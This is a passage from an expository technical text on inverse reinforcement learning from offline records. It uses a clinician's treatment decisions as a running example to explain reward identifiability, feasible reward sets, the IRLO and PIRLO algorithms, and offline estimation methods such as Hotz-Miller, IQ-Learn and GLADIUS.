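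*Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) provides a general way to check which predictions of this kind the data determine. The analyst starts with a question and tests whether every reward that fits the records leads to the same answer. If so, the analyst doesn't need to choose among the rewards.

Van der Laan and colleagues prove a similar result for comparing policies. Shaping adds the same amount to the value of every policy that starts from the same patients, so it cancels when the analyst subtracts one policy's value from another's. The analyst can therefore compare policies using the logarithm of the choice probabilities in place of the reward. In the example, always treating scores −0.13 and the clinician's actual policy averages −0.37, a difference of 0.24. The true reward gives the same difference, 2 − 1.76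 = 0.24.

The same method predicts what the expert would do if the hospital removed some of the options, but only if the dynamics and discount factor remain those that shaped the recorded decisions. Van der Laan and colleagues warn that if either changes, rewards that fit the records equally well will generally imply different rankings of policies and different gaps between them.

Rolland and colleagues found a case in which an analyst cannot recover the reward from any number of experts but may still be able to predict decisions. It arises when part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the expert does. Suppose the clinician is happier on sunny days. No action affects the weather, so this preference never affects a decision, and the analyst cannot learn it from any set of records. For the same reason, an analyst who only wants to predict decisions can ignore it.

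Their test for a new environment follows the same logic. If watching the expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward than the existing records do, every reward that fits those records also predicts the expert's behaviour there. They tried this on a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. With 400 states, the equations from two sets of records had a rank of 552 instead of the required 799, so much of the reward remained undetermined. The records were still enough to predict the firm's behaviour when productivity shocks were at least 15 times as large.

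Rolland and colleagues could also recover the firm's reward exactly by assuming that it was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, which left three weights to find instead of thousands of separate rewards. This worked because the simulated firm's reward had that form. A hospital analyst who leaves out something that the clinician cares about will get weights that are equally precise but wrong.

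### When the link from values to choices is unknown

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows how the expert's values lead to choices. But real people have habits, get tired and misjudge risks. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an analyst can't estimate both these failings and the reward from the same records without further assumptions.

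They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward into choices. Many combinations produce a clinician who treats 88% of patients:

- The clinician values treating by 2 more than waiting and follows the soft choice model.
- The clinician values waiting by 2 more than treating, and reliably favours the worse option.
- The clinician values nothing, and treats 88% of patients out of habit.

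Scientists' common preference for the simplest explanation doesn't help choose among these three, even when simplicity is defined precisely as the length of the shortest computer program that expresses each one. The second explanation is the first with two minus signs added, so it is barely longer. The third needs only a program that reproduces the behaviour, and every explanation has to contain that much information, so none can be much simpler. A true account of a human clinician, with real values and a realistic list of biases, would probably be longer than all three, because it has to separate values from biases and the behaviour can be reproduced without doing so.

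Analysts don't rely on simplicity alone. They also know that clinicians train for years to help patients, and can often ask them what they were trying to do. This seems enough to rule out the possibility that a clinician reliably favours the worse option. Armstrong and Mindermann would agree that people routinely make such judgements successfully, but they argue that the judgements draw on assumptions about human beings that are not in the records. Those assumptions are much weaker guides to subtler questions, such as how much of the 88% is habit.

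Researchers could also measure the planner separately by giving clinicians practice cases with stated goals, seeing how far their choices fall short, and applying the same error pattern to the hospital records. This replaces an untestable assumption with the at least plausible one that people err on the ward much as they do in an exercise. That assumption might fail for errors caused by fear or exhaustion.

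Some mistakes about the planner are also harmless. Suppose the clinician is twice as erratic in every state as the analyst assumes. The true numbers are then double the analyst's estimates, with a value gap of 4, a stable patient worth 6 and a reward of −2 for side effects. Side effects still count for a third as much as stability, and the prediction for the weaker drug is still 62%.

Errors that vary across types of decision distort the reward more. Suppose instead that the clinician is as erratic as assumed when deciding whether to treat, but 20% more erratic when discharging stable patients. The anchor method should then give 3.6 for the stable state instead of 3, and −1.6 for side effects instead of −1. A 20% error about one type of decision therefore changes the estimated reward for side effects by 60%.

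Skalse and Abate have studied such errors in general, in work that includes *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they conclude that very mild errors in the assumed choice model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose, for example, that treatment makes a patient permanently stable from the next day, that each stable day is worth 0.05, and that the value gap is again 2. With a discount factor of 0.99, the future benefit is 4.95, so the reward for side effects must be −2.95. With 0.98, the benefit is 2.45 and the reward is −0.45. Raising the discount factor by 0.01 therefore makes side effects look more than six times as burdensome, and no one could confidently rule out an error of that size for a real clinician.

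A distorted reward may still produce good decisions. Villin and colleagues report that their guarantees still hold under a wrong assumption about how erratic the expert is, with an added error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal. Rolland and colleagues show that their results hold for a wider family of choice models than the one based on entropy, though they leave open whether any model in that family describes how real people choose. These results are useful to someone who wants a policy that performs well, but much less useful to a hospital board that wants to know how heavily its clinicians weigh side effects, since weights of −0.45 and −2.95 would lead to quite different conversations with the staff.

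## What cannot be learned where the records are silent

Suppose the clinician in the example treats every patient with low blood pressure. The log then has thousands of rows of "low, treat, stable" and none in which the clinician waits. We have assumed so far that the analyst knows where each action leads, but this log contains no evidence of where waiting leads. Blood pressure might stay low, as it does in the example, or the patient might recover without treatment. More rows from the same clinician would not show which, because this clinician never waits when blood pressure is low.

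In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati and colleagues work out what an analyst can still conclude from such a log. They assume the expert always takes the best action, and the same one every time in a given state at a given step.

### The feasible reward set

Since many rewards fit the same behaviour, researchers often try to describe all of them instead of picking one. The *feasible reward set* contains every reward under which the expert's observed policy is optimal. If waiting leaves blood pressure low, it contains every reward for which

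reward for treating + worth of stable ≥ reward for waiting + worth of low

A tie counts as optimal.

An older definition, from Metelli and colleagues in 2021, requires the expert's policy to be optimal in every state, including states the expert never enters. Lazzati and colleagues require only that it earn the highest possible total reward from the usual starting states. What the expert would do in a state they never reach doesn't affect that total and cannot be learned from a log of their behaviour. Under the older definition, if the data miss at least one state at every step, the only rewards an offline analyst can be certain qualify are nearly constant ones, in which the expert gains nothing from reaching one state instead of another.

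Even under the newer definition, no method can learn the feasible set when a relevant action is missing from the data. Suppose two hospitals have identical logs, in which the clinician always treats and the drug always works. If the clinician waited instead, patients would stay ill in one hospital and recover in the other. The reward from the example (−1 for side effects, +3 for a stable patient) belongs to the feasible set in the first hospital but not in the second, where a clinician with those priorities would wait. Any method receives the same data from both hospitals, so it gives the same answer for both, and that answer must be wrong for at least one.

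### Two sets that can be learned

The analyst can instead consider every possible way of filling in the missing dynamics. Lazzati and colleagues define two sets on this basis:

- The *inner set* contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under every possible completion of the dynamics.
- The *outer set* contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under at least one completion.

The true feasible set lies between the inner and outer sets. A reward in the inner set is compatible with the expert's behaviour, and a reward outside the outer set is incompatible. If a reward falls between the two, the data do not determine whether it is compatible. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no method can learn tighter bounds from the data. If the data cover every action in every state, all three sets coincide.

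The table applies this to the clinician who always treats. In each row, waiting has an immediate reward of 0 and the low state is worth 0.

| Side effects | Stable patient | Value of treating | Waiting, if the patient stays low | Waiting, if the patient recovers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | Undecided |
| 0 | +2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Surely compatible |
| +2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Surely compatible |
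| −4 | +3 | −1 | 0 | 3 | Surely incompatible |

The analyst cannot certify the top row, which is the clinician's true reward. If waiting also led to the stable state, waiting would be worth 3 and treating 2, so always treating would be a mistake. The analyst can, however, certify the third row, even though it gives a stable patient no value.

### Records of the expert alone

This problem is general. Lazzati and colleagues prove that when all the data come from a deterministic expert, every surely compatible reward gives the expert's action at least as high an immediate reward as any alternative in the same state. The data don't rule out that the alternative leads to the best state available at the next step, and the expert's action can't lead anywhere better. So the expert's action is sure to do at least as well overall only if its immediate reward is at least as high.

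An analyst therefore can't establish from expert records alone that someone accepted a sacrifice now for a gain later. This is a serious limitation because many decisions auditors care about involve this trade-off. For example, surgeons cause pain to prevent disease, and drivers brake early to avoid collisions.

The analyst can always find a surely compatible reward by assigning 0 to whatever the expert did and −1 to everything else. But this reward only restates the log, and Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that it brings inverse reinforcement learning closer to behaviour cloning.

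The result seems to require too much certainty, since doctors know a good deal about what happens to untreated patients and the analyst can use that knowledge. If waiting patients recover with probability q, waiting is worth 3q under the true reward, so treating is at least as good whenever q is two-thirds or less. A rough estimate of q from a textbook might be enough. But then the conclusion about the clinician's priorities depends on the textbook as well as the log, and readers of the audit should know that.

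### What a second dataset adds

The analyst can also look for a second dataset from people who tried a wider range of actions than the expert, such as trainees or staff at a hospital with different habits. They don't have to be good at their jobs, because the analyst uses their records only to learn what each action leads to.

If such records show that waiting patients stay low, the top row of the table is surely compatible, because waiting is worth 0. Lazzati and colleagues prove that whenever an alternative's consequences are known and differ from those of the expert's action, some surely compatible reward gives the alternative the higher immediate reward. If the consequences are the same, the expert would have no later gain to justify giving up the higher immediate reward.

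This lets the analyst certify a sacrifice as an explanation, but it doesn't prove that one took place. The second and third rows are also surely compatible, since they differ from the first only by shaping. To choose among the three, the analyst still needs an anchor action or some other assumption about the reward.

Lazzati and colleagues assume for simplicity that the second dataset includes the expert's actions in the states the expert reaches. They note that a single log can also work if it records both what somebody else did in each case and what the expert would have done. A hospital could produce such a log by asking a senior clinician to annotate a trainee's old cases, which puts no patient at risk.

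Both datasets must follow the same dynamics. If the trainees let only their healthiest patients wait, and the log doesn't record how healthy they were, the second dataset will make waiting look safer than it is.

### From two datasets to a verdict

Lazzati and colleagues give two algorithms for estimating the inner and outer sets. The simpler one, IRLO (Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Offline data), takes the two datasets and works as follows:

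1. From the expert's records, list the states the expert reached at each step and the action they took there.
2. From the second dataset, list every combination of state, action and step that occurs.
3. For each of these, count how often each next state followed, and use the shares as estimates of the dynamics.
4. Treat these estimates as exact, allow any dynamics at all for the combinations that never occurred, and define the inner and outer sets accordingly.

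Each set usually contains infinitely many rewards, so a computer can't list them. Instead, the analyst proposes a reward, and the algorithm tests whether that reward belongs to each set. The algorithm works backwards from the last step and calculates the highest and lowest possible values of every action. Where data are missing, it assumes that the action leads to the best next state when calculating the highest value, and to the worst when calculating the lowest. For later steps, it assumes the expert's action in states the expert reached and the best available action elsewhere.

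The proposed reward passes the inner test if, in every state the expert reached, the lowest value of the expert's action is at least the highest value of each alternative. It fails the outer test if the highest value of the expert's action is below the lowest value of some alternative. With 80 states, three actions and 400 steps, the calculation takes only on the order of 8 million elementary operations per proposed reward.

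IRLO's weakness is in the fourth step. Suppose 70% of waiting patients actually recover. Waiting is then worth 2.1 under the reward of −1 and +3, so that reward is incompatible with always treating. If an analyst has records of 20 waiting patients, there is about a 39% chance that 13 or fewer of them recovered. In that case, IRLO will estimate the value of waiting at 1.95 or less and wrongly certify the reward.

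The second algorithm, PIRLO (the P stands for "pessimistic"), corrects this by replacing the single estimate with a *confidence set*, which contains all the dynamics that are reasonably consistent with the data. For each recorded combination, the probabilities may differ from the observed shares by a margin that shrinks as the number of cases grows. The expert's action may not lead to a state that the expert's records show they never reached. (If the second dataset shows the expert's action leading to such a state, PIRLO allows it.)

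PIRLO then keeps a reward in the inner set only if it is feasible under every candidate in the confidence set, and removes a reward from the outer set only if it is infeasible under every candidate. With high probability, the true feasible set lies between the two estimates even when the data are limited. Lazzati and colleagues call this property *inclusion monotonicity*. An algorithm could satisfy it by returning an empty inner set and an outer set of all rewards, so they also require both estimates to approach the correct sets as data accumulate.

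An exact test of the confidence set would be very hard to compute in general. PIRLO instead lets the expert's action and the alternative follow different dynamics from the confidence set, even if no single choice of dynamics could produce both values. This makes the inner set smaller and the outer set larger, so the guarantee still holds, but more rewards are left undecided.

In the example, suppose ten patients in the second dataset waited and none recovered. At 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives an upper limit of 68% for the true recovery rate. Waiting could therefore be worth as much as 2.03, and the clinician's true reward remains undecided. With eleven such patients, the limit falls to 65%, waiting is worth at most 1.95, and PIRLO certifies the reward.

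Close cases need far more data. If the recovery rate is 70% and the observed share matches it exactly, PIRLO needs about 7,000 waiting patients to rule out the same reward. With 13 recoveries among 20 patients, PIRLO reports the reward as undecided, whereas IRLO would have certified it.

### How much data this takes

The analyst needs the expert's records only to learn which states the expert reaches and which action they take in each. Because the expert is deterministic, one visit to each state is enough. The number of records needed therefore depends mainly on how often the rarest state appears, and not on how accurate the final answer has to be. If the expert reaches 100 combinations of state and step, and the rarest appears in one patient history in 1,000, then about 9,000 histories will include all 100 with high confidence.

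The second dataset needs more data because it has to support estimates of probabilities. Halving the permitted error quadruples the main part of the data required. That part also grows with the number of combinations of state, action and step in the data, multiplied by the cube of the number of steps. Longer histories can contain more combinations, so in the worst case the data required grows with the fourth power of the number of steps.

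How much rare cases matter depends on how the analyst measures error. An average weighted by how often each case occurs gives rare cases little weight, though each must still appear at least once. If the analyst wants the reward to be accurate everywhere, the number of records needed is inversely proportional to the frequency of the rarest state and action in the second dataset, so halving that frequency doubles the number needed.

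PIRLO has an additional requirement that depends on how rarely the second dataset contains the expert's own actions. PIRLO compares every alternative with the expert's action, so a wide margin of error on that action's value makes all the comparisons uncertain. A second dataset from someone who tried everything except the expert's actions would therefore be a poor choice. The additional requirement also grows with the sixth power of the number of steps, so doubling the length of each history multiplies it by 64.

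These figures are upper limits, and Lazzati and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could work with less data. For logs with many rare cases, they suggest treating any combination below a chosen frequency as though it never occurred. This reduces the data required but leaves more rewards undecided.

### Checking rewards for ten drivers

In an appendix, Lazzati and colleagues tried PIRLO on records of ten people driving in a simulator on a three-lane highway. Each drive lasts 400 steps, and at each step the driver can turn left, turn right or carry on. They reduced the 25 features that originally described each situation to five: whether the way is clear to the left, to the right and ahead, whether the car is changing lane, and which of five speed bands it is in. This gives 80 states. They took each driver in turn as the expert and used the pooled records of all ten as the second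 dataset.

They tested a "cloning" reward that gives positive values to whatever the driver did. Guided by an earlier study of the same drivers, they also wrote a reward by hand that penalises changing lane, having a car in front and having the right lane occupied. They then reversed the signs of the handwritten reward, so that it favours all three.

| Reward | Surely compatible | Undecided | Surely incompatible |
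|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 10 drivers | 0 | 0 |
| Handwritten | 0 | 6 drivers | 4 drivers |
| Handwritten, signs reversed | 0 | 0 | 10 drivers |

PIRLO ruled out the perverse reward for all the drivers, which is useful, but it certified only the reward that restates what they did. It never certified the reward that describes recognisable driving goals, even with the second dataset, which pooled ten people's driving.

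The four rejections are weak evidence about those drivers. With only five features, different situations looked identical, so drivers who may have been responding sensibly to other details appeared to act inconsistently. The theory assumes that drivers never act inconsistently. Lazzati and colleagues also removed records in which the two datasets disagreed about which states the expert could reach. Without this step, even the cloning reward, which is supposed to be compatible by design, would have failed the inner test.

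### Pessimism about the reward itself

*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, by Zhao, Wang and Bai, also uses pessimism to deal with offline data, but applies it to the numbers in the reward. The method starts from a formula that generates feasible rewards. The analyst chooses a value V for each state and a penalty of zero or more for each action the expert never takes, and then sets

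reward = V(state) − expected V(next state) − penalty, if the expert never takes the action

For the clinician, if V is 2 for the low state and 3 for the stable state, the reward for treating is 2 − 3 = −1. If V is 0 for patients who stay low and the penalty is 2, the reward for waiting is 2 − 0 − 2 = 0. Other choices of V and penalty produce the other feasible rewards.

The formula uses the expected value of the next state, which the analyst must estimate from data. Where data are scarce, the method lowers the reward so that, with high probability, it never exceeds the reward that the same V and penalties would give under the true dynamics. This discourages a policy trained on the learned reward from choosing an action just because the analyst overestimated it. Zhao, Wang and Bai prove that if the learned reward is also accurate for some nearly optimal policy, then a policy trained on it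 loses little under the true reward. They conclude that the inverse problem is not much harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, at least by this measure.

Lazzati and colleagues object that this method uses the older definition of the feasible set, which requires the expert to be optimal everywhere. With partial coverage, the method can make the expert only approximately optimal, and only if the data come from someone who behaves much like the expert.

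The choice between the methods probably depends on what the reward is for. Lowering uncertain rewards makes sense for training a cautious policy. But an auditor who sees a low reward for waiting might conclude that the clinician dislikes waiting, when the reward is low because the analyst had few cases of it. PIRLO would report the reward for waiting as undecided.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) combines records from several imperfect experts and takes the bolder step of requiring any action that none of them took to be worse than the best option by at least a fixed margin. Several people's records usually cover more actions than one person's, and an action they all avoid despite their different habits may well be bad. But it might also have been unavailable, or they might all have avoided it because they trained at the same hospital. The margin narrows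 the set of possible rewards by assumption, so it adds no information about where the missing actions lead.

### Experts who sometimes do something else

The negative result depends on the expert never varying. Under the soft choice model, every action has some chance of occurring, so unlimited records of the expert alone would eventually show where each action leads, and in principle no second dataset would be needed. For example, the records of the clinician who treats 88% of patients also show what happens when the other 12% wait.

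Real logs are finite, though, and in the model an action's probability falls exponentially as its value drops further below that of the best action. If treating is worth 7 more than waiting, the clinician waits about once in 1,100 cases. A log of 1,000 cases then has a 40% chance of containing no waiting patients, in which case it looks the same as a deterministic expert's log. With a gap of 10, the clinician waits about once in 22,000 cases. The log therefore has the least evidence about the actions the expert most wants to avoid, and in medicine or driving an auditor may want to understand those actions most.

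Rare cases can also mislead. If a clinician waits twice in 1,000 cases, the analyst has to rely on those two cases to estimate how often the clinician waits and what happens afterward. Both patients might have been unusual, or one of the records might be a data-entry error.

### When there are too many states to list

All the guarantees from the 2024 work assume a manageable list of states. A car's position and speed can take endless values, and no log will cover them all, so analysts usually describe each state and action with a few features and assume that the reward and dynamics depend on those features in a simple way. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) proves that these assumptions are not enough to learn the feasible set. In the worst case, any method needs at least one observation of the expert's choice in every state, even if the analyst can ask about any state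 directly.

The proof is easy to restate as a clinical example. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of patient, each kind involves a single decision, and treatment has the same reward θ for all of them, while waiting has a reward of 0. If the clinician treats every kind, any θ of zero or more is feasible. If the clinician treats 999 kinds and waits with the last, only θ = 0 makes both choices optimal. An analyst who has checked only 999 kinds, and found that the clinician treats all of them, can't tell which case applies.

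This result seems to show a fault in the definition more than an obstacle to understanding the clinician. Someone who treats 999 kinds of patient out of 1,000 evidently sees some benefit in treatment. Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a graded one, which measures how much the expert loses under the proposed reward compared with the best possible policy. If θ is 1 and all kinds of patient are equally common, the clinician loses only 0.001 per patient on average, so the reward is almost perfectly compatible.

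If the learner can explore, the amount of data needed to learn the dynamics under this measure depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. For offline data, Lazzati and colleagues again consider the best and worst cases over the missing dynamics. For the clinician who always treats, the true reward of −1 and +3 implies a loss between 0 and 1, while the reward of −4 and +3 implies a loss between 1 and 4. These ranges give an auditor more information than the labels "undecided" and "surely incompatible" because they show how badly each explanation could fail.

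Their offline guarantee still applies only to problems with a short list of states, and the amount of data required depends on the rarest case in the log. They leave large offline problems open because their way of measuring coverage doesn't carry over to features. Most driving logs and many hospital records have too many states for the guarantee, unless the analyst simplifies them as drastically as in the highway test.

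## Fitting a reward without running new policies

PIRLO evaluates a reward that someone has already proposed. Analysts usually find a reward by fitting it to the records, and the standard method does this by running a series of trial policies. Jarboui and Perchet (2021), in *Offline Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that analysts with only a fixed log can neither train these policies nor compare them with the expert, so offline methods have to calculate from the records what new trials would have shown.

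### Matching feature totals

One approach keeps Abbeel and Ng's assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, φ(s, a). The *feature expectations* of a policy π are the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average:

μ(π) = expected value of φ(s₀, a₀) + γφ(s₁, a₁) + γ²φ(s₂, a₂) + …

Multiplying these totals by the weights gives the policy's expected reward. A policy that matches the expert's totals therefore earns the same expected reward as the expert, whatever the weights are.

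In the treatment example, the features might be "treated" and "became stable", with weights of −1 and +3. The clinician's total is 0.88 for each feature, so the total reward is −0.88 + 2.64 = 1.76. Weights of 0 and +2 also give 1.76, because every treated patient becomes stable, so the two feature totals are always equal. Matching the totals therefore leaves the same ambiguity about the reward as before.

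The expert's totals come straight from the log. The hard part is to find the totals of a candidate policy that nobody has run. Suppose the clinician decides afresh every hour, treated patients stay stable, and waiting patients stay low. The only feature counts 1 for each hour of low blood pressure, and γ is 0.9. Write ψ(s, a) for the total that follows if a patient in state s gets action a and the candidate policy makes every later decision. Then

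ψ(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ × expected value of ψ(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from the candidate policy

Only the next action, a′, depends on the candidate policy, and a computer can sample it. Everything else comes from the log, because under the Markov assumption a patient who waits has the same chance of each outcome no matter who decided to wait.

To evaluate a candidate policy that always waits, we can start by guessing that ψ(low, wait) is 0. Each pass over the rows "low, wait, low" replaces the guess x with 1 + 0.9x, which gives 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and so on, approaching 10. The clinician's own total is 1.12, so we can tell from the log that always waiting would be far worse, even though no patient was treated that way. This method, *temporal-difference learning*, improves each estimate by comparing it with the estimate one step later. Klein and colleagues used it in 2011 to estimate feature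 expectations from a fixed log. Lee and colleagues did the same with neural networks in 2019 and called the method deep successor features.

The loop's first candidate may behave nothing like the expert. Suppose one in ten waiting patients recovers each hour, but the log has only 12 hours of waiting. There is a 28% chance that none of those hours ended in recovery, in which case the estimates are as follows.

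| Policy | True discounted hours low | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Always wait | 5.26 | 10 |

The same flaw in the data causes an error of 1% for the clinician's policy and 90% for the distant one. The analyst then adjusts the reward in response to the wrong total and trains the next candidate on the adjusted reward. Running that candidate online would expose the mistake, but nothing exposes it offline, and the loop may never get near the expert. An obvious remedy for this cold-start problem is to start from a clone of the expert, so that the early candidates mostly take actions the log covers.

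Temporal-difference learning can also fail when the values are easy to estimate. Kang gives an example with two states and a reward of zero everywhere, so both states have a true value of zero. State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. To save memory, the analyst stores a single number θ and estimates the states' values as θ and 2θ. The discount factor is 0.99, and 99% of the rows start in state 1. In each of those rows, the estimate for state 1 is θ but the discounted estimate for the next state is 1.98θ, so the algorithm moves θ further from zero. The rare rows from state 2 move it back only slightly. With a step size of 0.1, θ grows more than 10,000-fold in 100 average updates.

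If the data came from the policy under study, nearly every row would start in state 2 and θ would shrink to zero. The failure requires three conditions together, known as the deadly triad: a compressed description of the states, estimates built on other estimates, and data from a different policy. An analyst with few enough states can avoid it by storing a separate number for each. When driving logs or hospital records have too many states to list, an offline analyst usually faces all three conditions.

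Jarboui and Perchet estimate a candidate policy's visits without choosing features in advance. They train a classifier to distinguish the states and actions the candidate would reach from random rows of the log. If the classifier gives a state and action an 80% chance of coming from the candidate, the candidate visits it 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times as often as the log does. A second network learns to produce examples of these visits, which the algorithm compares with a few expert demonstrations to update the reward. Because the method multiplies frequencies in the log, it cannot estimate visits to states and actions missing from the log, so Jarboui and Perchet assume a separate exploratory dataset. They also found that training the parts one after another was unstable, so they merged two of them.

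In 2021 their policies outperformed behaviour cloning and two earlier offline methods on several simulated control tasks. This is little evidence that the rewards were right, because adversarial training leaves them ambiguous in the same way as in Fu, Luo and Levine's method.

### Making the recorded choices likely

Economists had a method for fixed records long before this. In Rust's bus study, the analyst estimates the dynamics first and then searches for the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable:

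1. Propose a reward, usually described by a few weights.
2. Start from any action values and apply the action-value equation over and over until they stop changing.
3. Convert the action values into choice probabilities, and calculate how likely these make the choices in the log.
4. Adjust the weights to make the log more likely, and return to step 2.

Rust called this the *nested fixed point* algorithm. The fixed point is the set of values that no longer change in step 2, and it is computed inside the search over rewards. The example below shows the search for a log of 88 treated patients and 12 who waited. Step 2 is trivial here because the clinician makes a single decision.

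| Value gap | Predicted share treated | Log-likelihood of the records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −69.3 |
| 1 | 73% | −43.3 |
| 2 | 88% | −36.7 |
| 3 | 95% | −40.9 |

The likelihood is highest at a gap of 2. The online loop ran policies with similar gaps on patients, but here the policy that treats half of them is only calculated, not run.

Kang describes this approach as statistically right but computationally impractical. Each pass in step 2 multiplies the error by the discount factor, so reducing the error to 1% of its initial size takes about 90 passes with a discount factor of 0.95 and about 460 with 0.99. Each pass covers every state, and the calculation starts again whenever the weights change. Five vital signs with 20 levels each give 3.2 million states, and ten give about 10 trillion. Su and Judd removed the nesting in 2012 by solving for the weights and values together, but their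 method still needs the dynamics and scales poorly with the number of state variables.

Hotz and Miller found a shortcut in 1993. Rust's method goes from values to choice probabilities, but the log already contains estimates of those probabilities, so the analyst can go the other way. Under the soft choice model,

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = log π(a | s) − log π(b | s)

Earlier, this step turned the clinician's 88% treatment rate into a value gap of 2. It doesn't require anyone to propose a reward or solve the clinician's decision problem.

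The anchor action then fixes the value of each state, as before. Instead of solving an equation for this value, the analyst can simulate a patient who receives the anchor at every step and take the discounted sum of −log π(anchor | s) over the states visited. If the anchor's reward is zero, this sum gives the value of the starting state.

This is fast, but it relies heavily on rare choices. The worth of a stable patient in the earlier example came from the 5% of stable patients whom the clinician kept on the ward. A log of 100 stable patients could easily contain three such cases, or eight. With three, a stable patient would be worth 3.5 and the reward for side effects would be −1.5. With eight, these values would be 2.5 and −0.5. With none, the formula gives no finite answer.

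Simulation also requires an estimate of the dynamics, and errors in that estimate accumulate along the simulated path. When the state has many variables, estimating the dynamics without assuming their form requires an infeasible amount of data. Hotz and Miller's method thus replaces Rust's computing problem with a data problem. Kang argues that the offline maximum likelihood method of Zeng and colleagues has the same data problem because it also fits a model of the dynamics, though it adds a penalty for unfamiliar cases.

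In 2019 Adusumilli and Eckardt proposed using temporal-difference learning to avoid the dynamics model. Their methods learn the value of each state from pairs of successive states in the log. They need the values for a patient who always gets the anchor action, but the log comes from an expert who also takes other actions. This mismatch brings back the deadly triad. Kang shows that one of the two methods can diverge, as in the two-state example. The other holds the previous estimate fixed while it fits the next, which makes each fit stable but doesn't guarantee that the sequence of fits converges to the right answer.

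### Learning action values directly

Since choices depend on action values, an analyst can also train a neural network to output those values directly. If the only goal is to make the recorded choices likely, this is behaviour cloning. For example, the network might learn that treating is worth 2 more than waiting, but values of 2 and 0 would fit the records as well as 102 and 100.

IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues published in 2021, goes a step further. It turns the action-value equation around and defines the reward as

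r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × expected value of log Σ exp Q(s′, b)

Every set of action values then has a reward that would produce it, so the analyst can search over action values alone. IQ-Learn chooses the ones that maximise the expert's average reward minus the value of the starting states and minus a penalty on large rewards.

Kang shows that, averaged over the expert's data, the first two terms of this objective reduce to the average log-likelihood of the expert's choices, which is what behaviour cloning maximises. Shaping leaves these terms unchanged, so only the penalty distinguishes among the rewards that fit, and it favours small values. Kang is also the lead author of a competing method, but anyone can check the algebra.

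For example, that preference may come from a penalty on the squared reward that is too weak to disturb the fit. Suppose the reward for waiting is fixed at 0 and the value of stability is counted as a reward received when the patient becomes stable. The rewards for side effects and stability must then add up to 2, and the penalty is smallest when each is +1. The analyst would conclude, without any supporting evidence about the clinician, that the clinician likes side effects, and would predict, also without such evidence, a treatment rate of 82% with the weaker drug when the true rate is 62%.

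AVRIL (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) learns a probability distribution over rewards alongside the action values. It fits the action values to the expert's choices and requires the reward they imply at each pair of successive steps to be plausible under the distribution. Rewards that differ only by shaping fit the expert's choices equally well, so their relative probabilities depend on the analyst's prior assumptions. An auditor who uses the distribution to measure uncertainty about the reward for side effects could therefore find it narrow only because the prior was narrow.

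### An error that more data does not remove

An anchor action could fix the level of the action values, as it does for Hotz and Miller. The analyst would train the network to fit the expert's choices and to satisfy the action-value equation wherever the expert took the anchor action. The natural way to enforce this equation, minimizing the average squared difference between its two sides, introduces a bias when each row has only one recorded next state.

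Suppose the drug works half the time, the reward for side effects is known to be −1, and a stable patient is worth 3. Treating is then worth exactly 0.5. Now check the correct value against individual rows. If the drug worked, the row suggests −1 + 3 = 2, and if it failed, the row suggests −1. The correct value misses by 1.5 in both cases, so the average squared error is 2.25 even though the equation holds perfectly. Kang proves the general rule:

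average squared one-step error = (true error in the equation)² + γ² × variance of the next state's value

In the example the true error is 0 and the variance is 2.25. More rows would only measure the 2.25 more precisely.

Unlike a constant, this surplus distorts the fit because it depends on the values the network is learning. The network can reduce it by assigning more similar values to the possible next states. Suppose other evidence supports a value of 3 for a stable patient, and any other value v adds a penalty of (v − 3)². The variance term adds v²/4. The sum is smallest at v = 2.4, so the analyst would understate the value of stability by a fifth even with unlimited data.

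Researchers call this the double-sampling problem, because two independent outcomes for the same case would solve it. Multiplying the two errors, instead of squaring one, gives the right answer on average. Getting two outcomes means running the case twice from the same starting point, which is possible in a simulator but not with a hospital patient. If states recur often, the analyst can instead average over many similar patients before squaring the error, but with dozens of continuous measurements, almost every patient's state is unique.

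### GLADIUS

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, estimate the surplus and subtract it. Their algorithm, GLADIUS, trains a second function, ζ(s, a), to predict the average value of the next state. On average, the squared distance between the next state's actual value and this prediction is the variance. In the example, ζ should be 1.5. The actual value is 3 or 0, so the squared distance is 2.25 either way, and subtracting it leaves the correct error of 0.

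Training alternates between two updates:

1. Hold the action values fixed, and adjust ζ to predict the value of the next state more accurately.
2. Hold ζ fixed, and adjust the action values to make all the recorded choices more likely and to reduce the corrected error in rows where the expert took the anchor action.

At the end, the algorithm computes the reward as Q(s, a) − γζ(s, a). If an action taken in a given state always has the same result, there is no variance to subtract, so the algorithm skips the first update.

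The first update has to keep up with the second. If ζ stayed at 1 in the example, the average squared distance would be 2.5, and the algorithm would subtract too much.

GLADIUS has an advantage over Rust's and Hotz and Miller's methods because it never estimates the dynamics. A dynamics model for a patient must give probabilities for every combination of vital signs an hour later, while ζ predicts one number, the average value of the patient's next state. Kang and colleagues note that an analyst can use the reward and the same log to predict the response to a new incentive without a dynamics model, but needs one to predict the response to a change in the dynamics, such as the weaker drug.

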